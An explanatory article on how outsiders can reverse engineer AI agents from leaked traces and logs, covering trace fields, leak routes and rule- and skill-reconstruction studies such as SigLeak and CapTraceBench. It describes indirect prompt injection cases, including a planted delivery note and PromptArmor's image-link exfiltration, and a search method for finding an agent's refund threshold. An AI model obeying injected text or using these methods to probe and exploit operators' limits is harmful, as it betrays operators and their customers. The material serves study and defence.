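# Reverse engineering of AI agents from their logs and the risk of manipulation by outsiders

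## What an AI agent's logs record

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading their results. Companies that run agents keep records of their operation, called logs, which can include an agent's instructions, a description of its tools and every step it took. Engineers read the logs to find out why something went wrong. An outsider who obtains them can reverse engineer the agent, meaning work out how it behaves, and then write inputs that push it towards an action its operator never intended. An outsider is anyone without authority to see the agent's internal workings, including a customer or supplier who can see part of its logs.

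### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into text. The harness, the software around the model, lets it act. The harness assembles the model's input from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tool schemas (a description of each tool's name, purpose and arguments) and the user's message. The model then either replies to the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness checks that the call is permitted, runs the tool, adds the result to the input and sends the entire input back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

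A fictional online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has three tools: `lookup_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. Its system prompt includes an instruction to approve refunds up to $50 and pass larger ones to a person. That limit is only in the prompt, so the payment software behind `issue_refund` would accept a larger sum.

A customer writes that a $38 teapot arrived cracked. The model requests `lookup_order`, and the result confirms the price and the delivery date. It then requests `issue_refund` for $38. The payment service takes too long to respond, so the harness returns an error. The model requests the same refund again, and this attempt succeeds. The model then requests `send_email` to confirm the refund and writes a closing reply to the customer.

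### From a run to a trace

A trace is the ordered log of one run, and its timed steps are called spans. Most of the shared vocabulary for agent traces comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data that programs emit about their own operation. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database vendor Greptime, shows a run as a tree. A parent span covers the whole job, each model call and each tool call has its own child span, and all the spans share one trace identifier. The teapot run has ten spans. The token columns count the word fragments that the model reads and writes.

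| Span | Duration | Tokens in | Tokens out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent refund-agent` (whole run) | 12.1 s | | | completed |
| 2. Model call | 1.2 s | 910 | 31 | requests a tool |
| 3. `execute_tool lookup_order` | 0.2 s | | | completed |
| 4. Model call | 1.4 s | 1,010 | 38 | requests a tool |
| 5. `execute_tool issue_refund` | 5.0 s | | | error: `timeout` |
| 6. Model call | 1.1 s | 1,075 | 38 | requests a tool |
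| 7. `execute_tool issue_refund` | 0.6 s | | | completed |
| 8. Model call | 1.3 s | 1,140 | 92 | requests a tool |
| 9. `execute_tool send_email` | 0.3 s | | | completed |
| 10. Model call | 0.9 s | 1,260 | 45 | final reply |

The table holds only metadata, meaning what a log contains besides message text, but a reader can still learn from it. The input grows with every model call because the harness resends everything before it. Subtracting the second span's 910 input tokens and 31 output tokens from the fourth span's 1,010 input tokens leaves 69, roughly the size of what `lookup_order` returned. The sequence of tool calls is also a bare decision trace, the part of a trace that shows what the agent chose at each step and, where the log has them, its stated reasons.

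### The fields and their defaults

OpenTelemetry gives each field a requirement level. Libraries that follow its conventions must fill in required fields, should fill in recommended ones, and leave opt-in fields empty unless the operator enables them. The table below applies the levels in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* to the refund agent.

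| Field | Level | What an outsider learns from the teapot run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent name, description and version | Required if the application supplies them | The agent handles refunds; a new version number dates a change |
| Model requested, model that responded | Required if available; recommended | Which model to rehearse against |
| Conversation identifier | Required if available | Which runs belong to the same conversation |
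| Token counts | Recommended | Approximate size of the prompt and of each tool result |
| Tool name | Recommended | The agent can look up orders, pay out money and send email |
| Tool description | Recommended if available | What the operator says each tool is for |
| Error type | Required if the step failed | The payment service timed out, and the agent tried again |
| System instructions | Opt-in | The $50 limit and the rule on passing larger requests to a person |
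| Tool definitions | Opt-in | Every argument each tool accepts, including any optional ones this run left out |
| Input and output messages | Opt-in | The complaint that led to an approval, word for word |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | The order number, the amount, and the order details that the model saw |

On the default settings, the trace omits the $50 rule but includes the tools' names and descriptions. A reader can also see that the agent looks up an order before paying, and that it repeats a payment request after a timeout without checking whether the original went through.

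OpenTelemetry's reasons for these defaults differ by field. It warns that input and output messages are likely to contain personal data, and gives a milder warning about sensitive information in system instructions, tool arguments and tool results. It gives no such warning for tool definitions, and advises against recording them by default because they "could be large", a storage concern. Newer wording in the field list of OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* applies this advice only to the optional parts of each definition. A library that followed the newer wording could record a bare list of the agent's tools without anyone having decided to reveal it.

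The opt-in fields also overlap. The input messages contain the chat history sent to the model, and OpenTelemetry's example of that field includes an earlier tool call with its arguments and result. In the teapot run, the input messages of the tenth span would repeat everything from the complaint to the confirmation email. An operator who records messages but leaves tool arguments and results switched off therefore withholds very little. The input messages can also contain the system prompt, since instructions an application sends in the chat history belong in that field.

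An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* let libraries capture prompts and completions as long as they offered a way to turn the capture off. Under the later version, libraries should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the operator opts in. An operator who wants the content can either write it onto the spans or keep it in separate storage, with its own access controls, and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option suitable for settings such as pre-production testing, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or are met by the storage. It recommends the second for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. It also specifies that an upload routine, once configured, should receive the content whether or not the opt-in switches are on, so the messages may have been stored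 even if the message fields in a trace are empty.

OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions may still change. According to Greptime, the documentation site was at v1.41 in May 2026 and the conventions still had "Development" status, which means that field names and structures are not final. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions into their own repository in June, and that as of 21 August this repository had no official release and still carried the Development label. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice confirms the new location. By default, existing libraries should keep emitting whichever version they already used, v1.36 or earlier, until the operator chooses the newer format. Two operators with identical agents may therefore hold logs with different field names and different amounts of text.

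### Why operators record so much

Imoh (2026) points out in *What Is AI Observability?* that an AI feature can return a wrong answer while every service it depends on reports success, so ordinary monitoring doesn't detect the error. Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, describes agents that respond to a failed tool call by retrying until it works or inventing a plausible but incorrect answer. The teapot customer sees one confirmation email, and only the trace shows two refund requests. If the first request went through after the timeout, the shop has refunded the customer twice.

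Operators also keep traces to track cost. Providers charge by the token, and Sentry observes that the bill usually arrives as one monthly figure that doesn't show which model or conversation incurred the charges. Traces let an operator divide that figure by call. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product that also separates cached from uncached tokens, which is useful because cached input is typically cheaper.

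Logs kept for audits record a different kind of detail. An organisation can route its model and tool calls through Snowflake's gateway, which records the identity behind each tool call and whether the call completed, failed or was "denied by policy". The shop could use such a record to show an auditor which account sent the $38 refund. The record would also be useful to an outsider, because each denial shows where the harness enforces a limit.

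Some uses of logs require the full text. Sentry publishes a recipe for turning recorded customer conversations into test cases, with the first user message as the input and the agent's last reply as the output to be scored. Recording has also become easier to set up. Any call that passes through Snowflake's gateway produces a span, and the only change the client needs is to point at the gateway. Smith reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a public beta in October 2026 of a feature that exports agent traces to the monitoring tools developers already use.

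Most of these accounts come from companies that sell logging products, so they are good evidence of what the products can record but weak evidence of how many operators turn on text logging. Greptime asserts that most production teams end up keeping content in external storage, but it cites no survey and sells a database for that purpose. Snowflake, however, notes that teams often sample or discard agent traces to save money, so some runs will leave no complete trace. It also notes that these traces are longer and contain more spans than those of conventional applications.

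### What a leak exposes, and to whom

A leaked log can cause three kinds of harm. It can expose personal data, such as the teapot customer's name and address. It can expose credentials, such as a payment-service key that a developer carelessly passed as a tool argument. It can also expose how the agent works, including the $50 limit, the order of its checks, and its tendency to retry.

Reverse engineering concerns the third harm, exposure of how the agent works, and remedies for the other two do little to reduce it. The shop can replace a stolen key within the hour and delete every customer's name from the log, but anyone who reads the rest still learns that the shop pays a $49 claim without a human checking it. Changing how the agent works takes longer than replacing a key, because the shop has to rewrite and retest the agent's design.

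How much an outsider can learn depends on where they stand.

- Someone who reads full traces has the message text, the system prompt and the tool results along with the metadata. At the shop, this person reads the $50 rule in the operator's own words.
- Someone who reads metadata only has tool names, their order, token counts, timings and error types, which is close to what OpenTelemetry's defaults produce. Tool descriptions blur the line, since they are text that the defaults include when available.
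- Someone who only talks to the agent has no log at all. This person sees the replies, how long each one takes, and effects such as a refund or an email, and can learn more by asking for refunds of different sizes and noting which ones go to a person.

The same party can hold more than one of these positions. A business customer whose account page shows the metadata of its own cases could design requests and watch which tools each one triggers. Combining the two sources is much more informative than using either alone.

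An outsider's knowledge of how an agent works becomes dangerous when they can also put text in the model's input. They can type it into the conversation or use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Indirect injection is possible because, in the loop described above, the harness adds each tool result to the same input that holds the operator's instructions. The model receives all of it as text and may not treat the result purely as information. For example, if `lookup_order` returns the delivery note that a customer typed at checkout, the customer can put a sentence in the model's input without addressing the agent, and a full trace of the teapot run would show them that the note gets there.

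## How agent logs reach outsiders

Outsiders obtain agent records by four main routes. An operator can leave a server open to the internet. A supplier that handles the agent's traffic can read it, or an attacker can steal it from the supplier. A developer, or the agent itself, can publish records in a public code repository. Log viewers and exports can also show logs to the wrong people. Security researchers have documented leaks or flaws on each route, but they usually count exposed machines, files or passwords rather than agents whose workings became readable.

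### Servers open to the internet

Programs that run language models often answer requests over a network, and if the owner doesn't require a password, anyone who finds the address can query them. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open in this way. Its log entries included users' chat histories and secret keys, though the database belonged to a chatbot service rather than an agent with tools.

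llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware, has an optional debugging endpoint, a network address that returns the text of prompts sent to the model. Its documentation strongly advises against enabling the endpoint in production. In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 llama.cpp servers reachable at any given time, 117 of which returned prompts to anyone who requested them.

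Few of the 117 exposed anything useful. The latest prompt on 50 of them was a stock test question about the uncertainty principle, and another 44 held no prompt. The remaining 23 included test material, such as prompts for multiple-choice quizzes, and three chatbots running long erotic role-plays. UpGuard collected the prompts of two of these chatbots once a minute for 24 hours and found 952 distinct messages. It used the first 100 characters of each message as a sample of the system prompt and counted 108 different openings. Both numbers are approximate, because UpGuard would have missed any message that appeared and disappeared between two readings, and would have counted two role-plays with the same opening as one.

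The text revealed how the chatbots worked because it included their standing instructions. UpGuard found no corporate data, and it did not report anyone using the prompts to steer any system.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys did a much larger study of Ollama, a similar program. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 distinct hosts in 130 countries. Of this cumulative total, 36% appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations.

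Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which means that the model can request a tool call. SentinelOne infers that these hosts can execute code and reach outside systems, but that also requires a harness with real tools. The label doesn't show whether a host had one, so the share running working agents could be much lower. Some servers returned their system prompts, and SentinelOne counted at least 201 hosts whose prompts used a standard template that removes safety guardrails. It gives no total for hosts with readable system prompts, so the study can't show how often agents' instructions are exposed this way. SentinelOne also explains how an attacker could question an exposed assistant about internal documents, but reports no instance of this.

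Software flaws can expose prompts that the operator never chose to display. NewMaxx (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, including system prompts, keys and other users' conversations. Ollama released a fix in February 2026 but didn't label it as a security update in the release notes, so many operators didn't realise they needed it. Cyera Research, which disclosed the flaw in May, estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. That figure includes servers with the fix and doesn't measure how many leaked data.

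An ordinary web mistake can expose an agent's workings to outsiders. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes an AI assistant at a large, unnamed organisation whose server was running in debug mode, a setting that answers errors with a detailed report meant for developers. One malformed request produced a page with the full system prompt, a list of every address on the server, and an administrator's username and password. With that password the researchers could read every conversation and the usage logs, and could change the settings that governed the assistant's behaviour. An outsider with the same access could reconfigure the agent without having to trick it. The researchers reported the problem and the organisation fixed it. The paper describes no misuse by anyone else.

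Attackers probe exposed AI servers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoy servers that imitated AI programs and drew prompt injection attempts, as well as attack tools adapted to each program's internals. Several of these programs, including Ollama and LangChain, are open source, so an attacker can learn their internals from published code without a leaked log.

### Suppliers that handle the traffic

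Many operators rent access to a model instead of running one themselves. An inference provider (a company that runs models for others) then receives the model's entire input on every call. If the refund shop rented its model, the provider would receive the $50 rule five times during the teapot run.

The operator may not know who that provider is. Aggregators such as OpenRouter accept requests at a single address and distribute them among many providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each provider's practices determine whether anyone logs the prompts and who can read them.

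Dragos, an industrial security company, tested what happens to such prompts. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service (AWS). According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Dragos sent each secret only once, to a single provider, so any use of a secret identified the prompt that had leaked.

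Attackers broke into at least three hosting providers, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tested some keys within hours, and the stolen keys eventually appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the bait, so Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

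Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on a marketplace for model access could view and keep customers' prompts with standard logging features, without having to break in. Dragos traced these leaks by sending identical requests containing bait to the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to someone using the bait.

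Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory also opened the planted links. UA.News reports that they opened links from more than half of the requests sent to the laboratory's models from July to October. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention, settings meant to stop a provider from keeping prompts. Some of this traffic went through American hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models. An opened link may only mean that an automated system fetched it, but one link also appeared in a company's internal chat in China.

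The test is strong evidence that prompts leak, but two million is the number of prompts that Dragos sent, not the number that leaked. The bait triggers an alarm when someone tries a stolen key, but it can't detect someone who only reads and studies a system prompt. The hosting breaches gave attackers whole prompts, which for a real agent would include details of how it works. The published accounts describe those attackers pursuing credentials, not steering the agents whose prompts they had copied.

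OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. By 1 December it had not named the three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* treats those companies' own disclosures as separate from the removals.

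The disclosures are informative in any case, because they describe different failures. As ENTER.CO relates them:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for a code repository, which let a third party download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling OpenRouter requests for one DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
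- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for models made by the company MiniMax to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

Only Together AI's account involves stored logs. A promise not to store prompts would not have stopped an attacker on a live server or kept a request from going to the wrong company.

An agent can reveal its workings in detail to whoever answers its model calls. Security Arsenal describes a researcher who put a decoy model server online. Automated scanners found it, and directories of free model services began to list it under the names of popular models. A real coding agent then connected. In that single session, its request contained the conversation history, a listing of files and a full list of the tools it could run on the developer's machine. The researcher could have answered with a tool call of their own choosing but took no action.

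A dishonest supplier can steer an agent this way without any reverse engineering. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* (2026) summarises a study of third-party routers, which decrypt each message to pass it on and can therefore read or alter it. The study documented routers that inserted malicious content into agents' traffic and stole credentials, and its examples include theft from a cryptocurrency wallet. Because the operator of such a router can rewrite messages in transit, they don't need to study logs to learn which inputs the agent would obey.

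### Public repositories and comment threads

Developers can publish agent records by accident when they share code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before it runs a command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a software security company, found 104,185 copies of this file in 103,617 public GitHub repositories. The files in 1,994 of those repositories, about 2%, contained a total of 2,539 secrets, such as database passwords and cloud keys.

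The same file also reaches npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scanner that the security company Lakera built to look for the file there. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages included the file, and 33 files held live credentials. That is about one settings file in 13, a higher rate than Apiiro's, which is a share of repositories and covers secrets in general.

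Both scans measure leaked secrets, but the settings file also reveals part of how the agent works, even when it contains no password. It lists commands that the harness will run without asking anyone, so an outsider who reads it learns which actions no human will check. The relevant count for this kind of exposure is closer to 104,185 files than to 1,994 repositories, although many of the files may list only harmless commands. The file doesn't include the system prompt or a trace of the agent's decisions. Apiiro also found secrets in published chat transcripts and agent memory files, which can reveal far more, but Cybernews gives no count for those. It reports no case of an outsider using any of these files to steer an agent.

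Anthropic and Apiiro explain the leak differently. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied that the tool automatically tells Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore the file. He believed people had created and added the exposed copies manually. Apiiro points out that the instruction is stored on the developer's machine rather than in the project, so it fails when someone copies the project elsewhere. Apiiro also found that Claude had co-authored the change to the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets, so manual mistakes are unlikely to explain all the leaks.

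Some agents publish their output by design. A project can set up an agent to read each incoming bug report or pull request (a proposed change to the code), run commands and post the results in the public discussion. Anyone can submit text to such an agent and read what it posts. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories, using the vendors' default configurations. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a weakness the agents shared. The harness approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output by default. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets in this way.

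Each time Anthropic fixed a flaw, Meged also learned from the fix where the company had redrawn the boundary between safe and unsafe commands, and therefore where to look next. He used his knowledge of an agent's workings to steer it, but he got that knowledge from fixes and tests, not from a leaked log. Anthropic paid him bounties for his reports. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* adds that the vendors have issued fixes and that Novee found similar configurations in over 100 public repositories.

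Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University got a similar result with three agents that work on GitHub. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that text in a pull request title or a comment could make the agents put credentials in a public comment or a code change. These tests mostly leaked credentials, but anyone reading a public thread can also see what the agent did with the text in each request, which gives them a partial trace of its decisions.

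Microsoft (2026) began studying Claude Code's GitHub agent after observing prompt injection attempts in public repositories. These attempts are evidence that attackers, and not only researchers, try to steer agents there, but they don't show that the attackers studied the agents' logs first. Microsoft found that the agent's file-reading tool lacked a restriction that applied to its command line, so the tool could expose the operator's key for the model service. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128.

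### Log viewers and customer exports

A tool for reading logs can also leak them. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a flaw in the page where developers review conversations recorded by OpenAI's service. The page displayed model output with its formatting, so it loaded any image the output linked to. PromptArmor built a mock application that checks the identity of bank customers, and planted instructions in a web source the application consulted. The model followed them and produced an image link with the customer's details in its address. The application blocked that reply, but when a developer opened the conversation on the log page, the page requested the image and sent the details to the attacker's server.

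The demonstration exposed personal and financial data, but not how the agent works. The same flaw could presumably have leaked the system prompt too, because the model's input contains it. Unlike in reverse engineering, the attacker steered the agent first and obtained data from the log viewer afterwards. PromptArmor describes no attack on a real application.

PromptArmor submitted the flaw through an outside bug-reporting service in November 2025, and the service's reviewers closed the report in December as not applicable, before OpenAI had seen it. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, and it reopened the report in January 2026 with a fix under way.

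A company can also disclose how its agent works directly to customers. Business customers often want an export of their account activity to show their own auditors. Pan's *The Debug Logger That Put Your System Prompt* describes a customer who opened such an export and found the system prompt, including the policy for refusing requests. Pan names no organisation, so the account illustrates how such a leak can happen but isn't evidence that one did.

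In Pan's account, engineers had added the system prompt to an internal log to tell which version had produced a bad answer. An automatic filter checked the log for personal data, but it let the prompt through because the prompt read like ordinary product text. Another team later included the field in the customer export because some customers wanted to know which prompt had handled their queries. Both teams had sensible reasons, but no one was responsible for checking how their changes combined.

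At the refund shop, the same sequence would show the $50 limit to every business customer who downloads an export. The shop might never find out. The customer in Pan's account reported the field, but one who intended to exploit it would have good reason not to.

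## Reconstructing an agent from the text of its logs

Someone with an agent's full traces can copy some facts, such as the name of a tool, from a single run. If the log records the agent's decisions but not the rule that produced them, the reader has to infer the rule by comparing many runs. Deleting the rule from the log doesn't prevent this, because the decisions remain.

### Facts in plain text

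A full trace of the refund agent shows the $50 limit and the tools' arguments. In other agents, the arguments can include settings the operator considers private. *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional agent that investigates security alerts. The agent's report shows a customer only which network traffic it flagged. The trace also shows that the agent called a detection tool with a window of 300 and measured a score of 6.4, and both numbers are clues to the thresholds in its instructions.

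Those instructions belong to a skill, a folder of instructions, reference data and scripts that an agent opens for relevant tasks. Companies sell access to agents but keep the skills secret, so several research groups have tested whether outsiders can reconstruct the skills.

Sometimes there is little to reconstruct because the log already describes the agent's method. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) includes the trace of an agent that analysed why a lake was warming. The agent opened its three skill files, and the results in the trace summarise the method. Later steps name the statistical test the agent chose and include the start of a script it wrote.

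### Finding the refund limit

Suppose the shop deletes the system prompt from every log, including the copies in the input messages, but leaves the tool calls. An outsider notes the amount of each claim and whether the agent called `issue_refund` or emailed a staff member.

| Claim | What the agent did | Range that must contain the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $38 | Paid | $38 or more |
| $72 | Emailed staff | $38 to $72 |
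| $45 | Paid | $45 to $72 |
| $51 | Emailed staff | $45 to $51 |
| $49.50 | Paid | $49.50 to $51 |

After five runs, the outsider has placed the limit between $49.50 and $51. People tend to choose round numbers, so $50 is the obvious guess. A claim for exactly $50 would show whether the agent pays that amount or only amounts below it.

The more decisions the outsider has, the narrower the range. Assume that the log contains n independent claims, and that each claim is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. Moving up from the limit, the average distance to the next claim is about 100/(n + 1) dollars. The average distance down to the nearest claim below is about the same, so the two distances add up to:

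Expected gap around the limit ≈ 200/(n + 1) dollars

The gap is $10 after 19 decisions and $1 after 199. It is about twice the average gap between neighbouring claims, because a given point is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. The formula works for a limit near the middle of the range but overstates the gap near either end, because the end of the range cuts one side short.

The calculation also assumes that the limit never changed, that the amount alone decided each case, and that the agent made no mistakes. The model may occasionally pay a $60 claim despite its instructions. A single such run would put the highest payment above the lowest referral, and the outsider would have to look for the limit that leaves the fewest exceptions. If the shop raised the limit in March, runs from before and after would contradict each other, although the agent's version number might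 show when it changed.

Real claims also cluster around common prices. If a shop's claims never fall between $42 and $58, someone with thousands of its logs may still know only that the limit is somewhere in that range.

An outsider who can submit claims as well as read logs can choose which amounts to test instead of waiting for useful ones. Claiming the midpoint of the remaining range each time would narrow a $100 range to less than a dollar in seven claims, and to a cent in 14. Tsai and colleagues automated a similar search. Their attack submits a batch of cases that covers a plausible range, finds where the agent's decision changes, and may then submit a second batch around that point. If the decisions switch back and forth, it records no cutoff.

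### Telling a rule from a habit

An agent may always make one tool call before another even if the second doesn't depend on the first. If `lookup_order` comes before `issue_refund` in all of 300 runs, the outsider can be about 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1% of similar runs. To learn whether the refund depends on the lookup, the outsider needs runs in which the lookup failed or found no order. If the agent never pays in those runs, the lookup probably works as a check. If it sometimes pays anyway, it doesn't require a successful lookup before paying.

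How the agent recovers from errors also becomes clearer over many runs. The teapot trace contains only one timeout, but a log with dozens would show how many times the agent retries and what it does when the retries run out.

Two explanations can fit the same logs. If every claim above $50 was for electronics, the agent might be referring claims because of their price or because of the product. More claims of the same kind won't distinguish between them, but a few electronics claims below $50 could.

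Geng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Skills Matter* that the behaviour in an agent's logs could come from the task, the underlying model or chance rather than the operator's instructions. Their method, SigLeak, gives an agent the same task twice, once normally and once with an instruction not to use its skills. A model then compares the two traces and treats the differences as signs of the hidden skill. It drafts the skill from six pairs of traces and refines the draft with up to six more pairs.

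Geng and colleagues compared the reconstructed skills with the originals, rule by rule. For an agent running GPT-5.4-mini, SigLeak recovered an average of 20.1% of the original rules, with partial credit for close matches. A simpler method that summarised ordinary traces recovered 16.4%. A model that saw only a short description of the task, and no traces, guessed 13.5%, about two-thirds of SigLeak's score.

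SigLeak recovered more than generic advice. Geng and colleagues tested it on three skills for working with research papers, using the same task description for each. Every reconstruction resembled its own original more than it resembled the other two skills. For example, on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy, the reconstruction of a skill for reading papers' source files scored 19.64% against its original and at most 4.17% against the other two.

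Someone with only leaked logs can't ask the agent to repeat a task without its skill. They could instead give the task to their own model, as Tsai and colleagues did, and discount whatever that model does without special instructions.

Protecting a skill from direct questions doesn't stop this kind of inference. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted skills by prompting agents to reveal them. This prompting approach recovered nothing when Geng and colleagues added an instruction against disclosure to every agent they tested, but SigLeak still worked.

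### How useful a reconstructed skill is

An outsider can recover a useful procedure without matching the original rule by rule, so Xu and colleagues measured how much a model improves when given someone else's traces. They built a benchmark, CapTraceBench, for their work on rewriting traces before release. It contains 75 long tasks in seven fields, including chemistry, finance and software security, and 154 skills from public repositories. They chose skills with specialist content that a model couldn't work out from the task instructions alone. An automatic checker for each task checks the final result and the steps along the way.

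Agents with the original skills first completed the tasks and left traces. The reader, a model or group of models playing the outsider, then received the traces but not the skill files, hidden prompts or model weights. Xu and colleagues tested three ways of using the traces:

- In extraction, a model writes a new skill document from the traces.
- In evolution, several agents study successful and failed traces and revise a skill document over multiple passes.
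- In retrieval, a search finds the traces most similar to the current task and adds them to the model's input as examples.

The instructions for all three methods asked for reusable procedures and discouraged copying final answers. Xu and colleagues ran six models (three Claude models, two Gemini models and one GPT model) on each task five times. Their main measure is normalized skill transfer, which expresses the benefit of the traces as a share of the benefit of the original skills:

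Normalized skill transfer = (score with traces − score without skills) / (score with original skills − score without skills)

The score is the average percentage of a task's step-by-step checks that a run passes. On average, the six models scored 68.0% without skills, 76.5% with the original skills and 73.5% with skills extracted from unedited traces. The transfer is therefore (73.5 − 68.0)/(76.5 − 68.0) = 5.5/8.5 = 64.7%.

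| What the model had | Checks passed | Normalized skill transfer | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 68.0% | 0% | 45.2% |
| Traces, by retrieval | 71.8% | 44.7% | 50.1% |
| Traces, by extraction | 73.5% | 64.7% | 53.9% |
| Traces, by evolution | 73.7% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| Original skills | 76.5% | 100% | 58.1% |

A transfer of 64.7% means that the extracted skills provided 64.7% of an 8.5-point improvement, not that the reader recovered 64.7% of the skill's text. For one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the evolved skills scored higher than the originals, at 69.0% against 68.7%. The choice of score affects the ranking. Applying the same formula to fully completed tasks gives 38% for retrieval, 53% for evolution and 67% for extraction.

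Traces helped most where the models lacked specialist knowledge. They added 2.1 to 2.7 points on easy tasks and 6.5 to 10.5 points on hard ones. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of retrieved traces from one to eight, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 73.7% to 76.5%, compared with 72.1% without skills.

These results come from the same tasks that produced the traces, so they show that a reader can repeat a procedure, but not that it can apply the procedure to a new problem. Some of the benefit may also come from copying the method rather than inferring it. If other traces show the agent opening its skill files, as in the lake example, the reader could copy parts of the method directly.

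Xu and colleagues also don't report how well a model does with a skill that another model wrote without seeing any traces. Geng and colleagues made that comparison on five other sets of tasks. The transfer formula, applied to their average success rates, gives about 76% of the original skills' benefit for SigLeak's skills and 36% for skills written from the task description alone. Skills written that way may help less on CapTraceBench, because Xu and colleagues chose skills that the task instructions don't give away. Even so, part of the 64.7% could come from having any written procedure at all.

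### What traces add to final answers

Many customers see an agent's answers but not its traces. Tsai and colleagues measured how much difference traces make, using tasks that the reconstruction process had never seen. Their attack proposes competing versions of a hidden rule, designs an ordinary-looking job on which they would produce different results, and keeps the version that matches what the agent does. It then writes a complete skill, including any scripts.

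The researchers attacked an agent running Claude Opus 5 and installed the reconstructed skills on another model, GLM-5.3. One comparison used the same jobs throughout and varied only what the attacker could see. GLM-5.3 completed 31.4% of its attempts without skills and 62.9% with the original skills. With skills reconstructed from final answers and returned files, it completed 40.0%, which is 27.3% of the gain from the originals. When the attacker could also see the agent's tool calls and their results, it completed 56.7%, or 80.4% of the gain. The difference was smaller on intermediate checks, where the reconstructed skills provided 71.6% and 87.0% of the gain.

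The test used only five tasks, and the attack's results vary considerably between attempts. In a separate experiment on defences, Tsai and colleagues repeated the attack on final answers with its default settings and no additional defence. An agent using the resulting skills passed 39.5% of the intermediate checks, compared with 76.4% in the main experiment and 56.6% with no skills. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

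The attack rarely recovered exact numbers from final answers. It found one of the 31 threshold rules in the original skills and one of the 104 constants, or five if a constant within 1% counts as a match. The refund limit is a much easier target, because the outsider already suspects that the refund amount matters and can see that amount in every run. A skill can apply its thresholds to values that the agent calculates partway through a task, which may appear in a trace but not in the final answer.

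### Using traces to improve another model

An outsider can also benefit from traces without working out any rules. *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 124 traces from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to improve smaller models that anyone can download. The paper tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The traces came from 33 of these tasks. The method relies on tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved in some attempts and failed in others.

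Du and colleagues ran the text of the traces through the smaller model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They matched similar moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averaged the differences between the activations at those moments. The result is a direction, a fixed pattern of small changes to the activations. When the smaller model worked on a task, they added this direction to its activations before each response. They did not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

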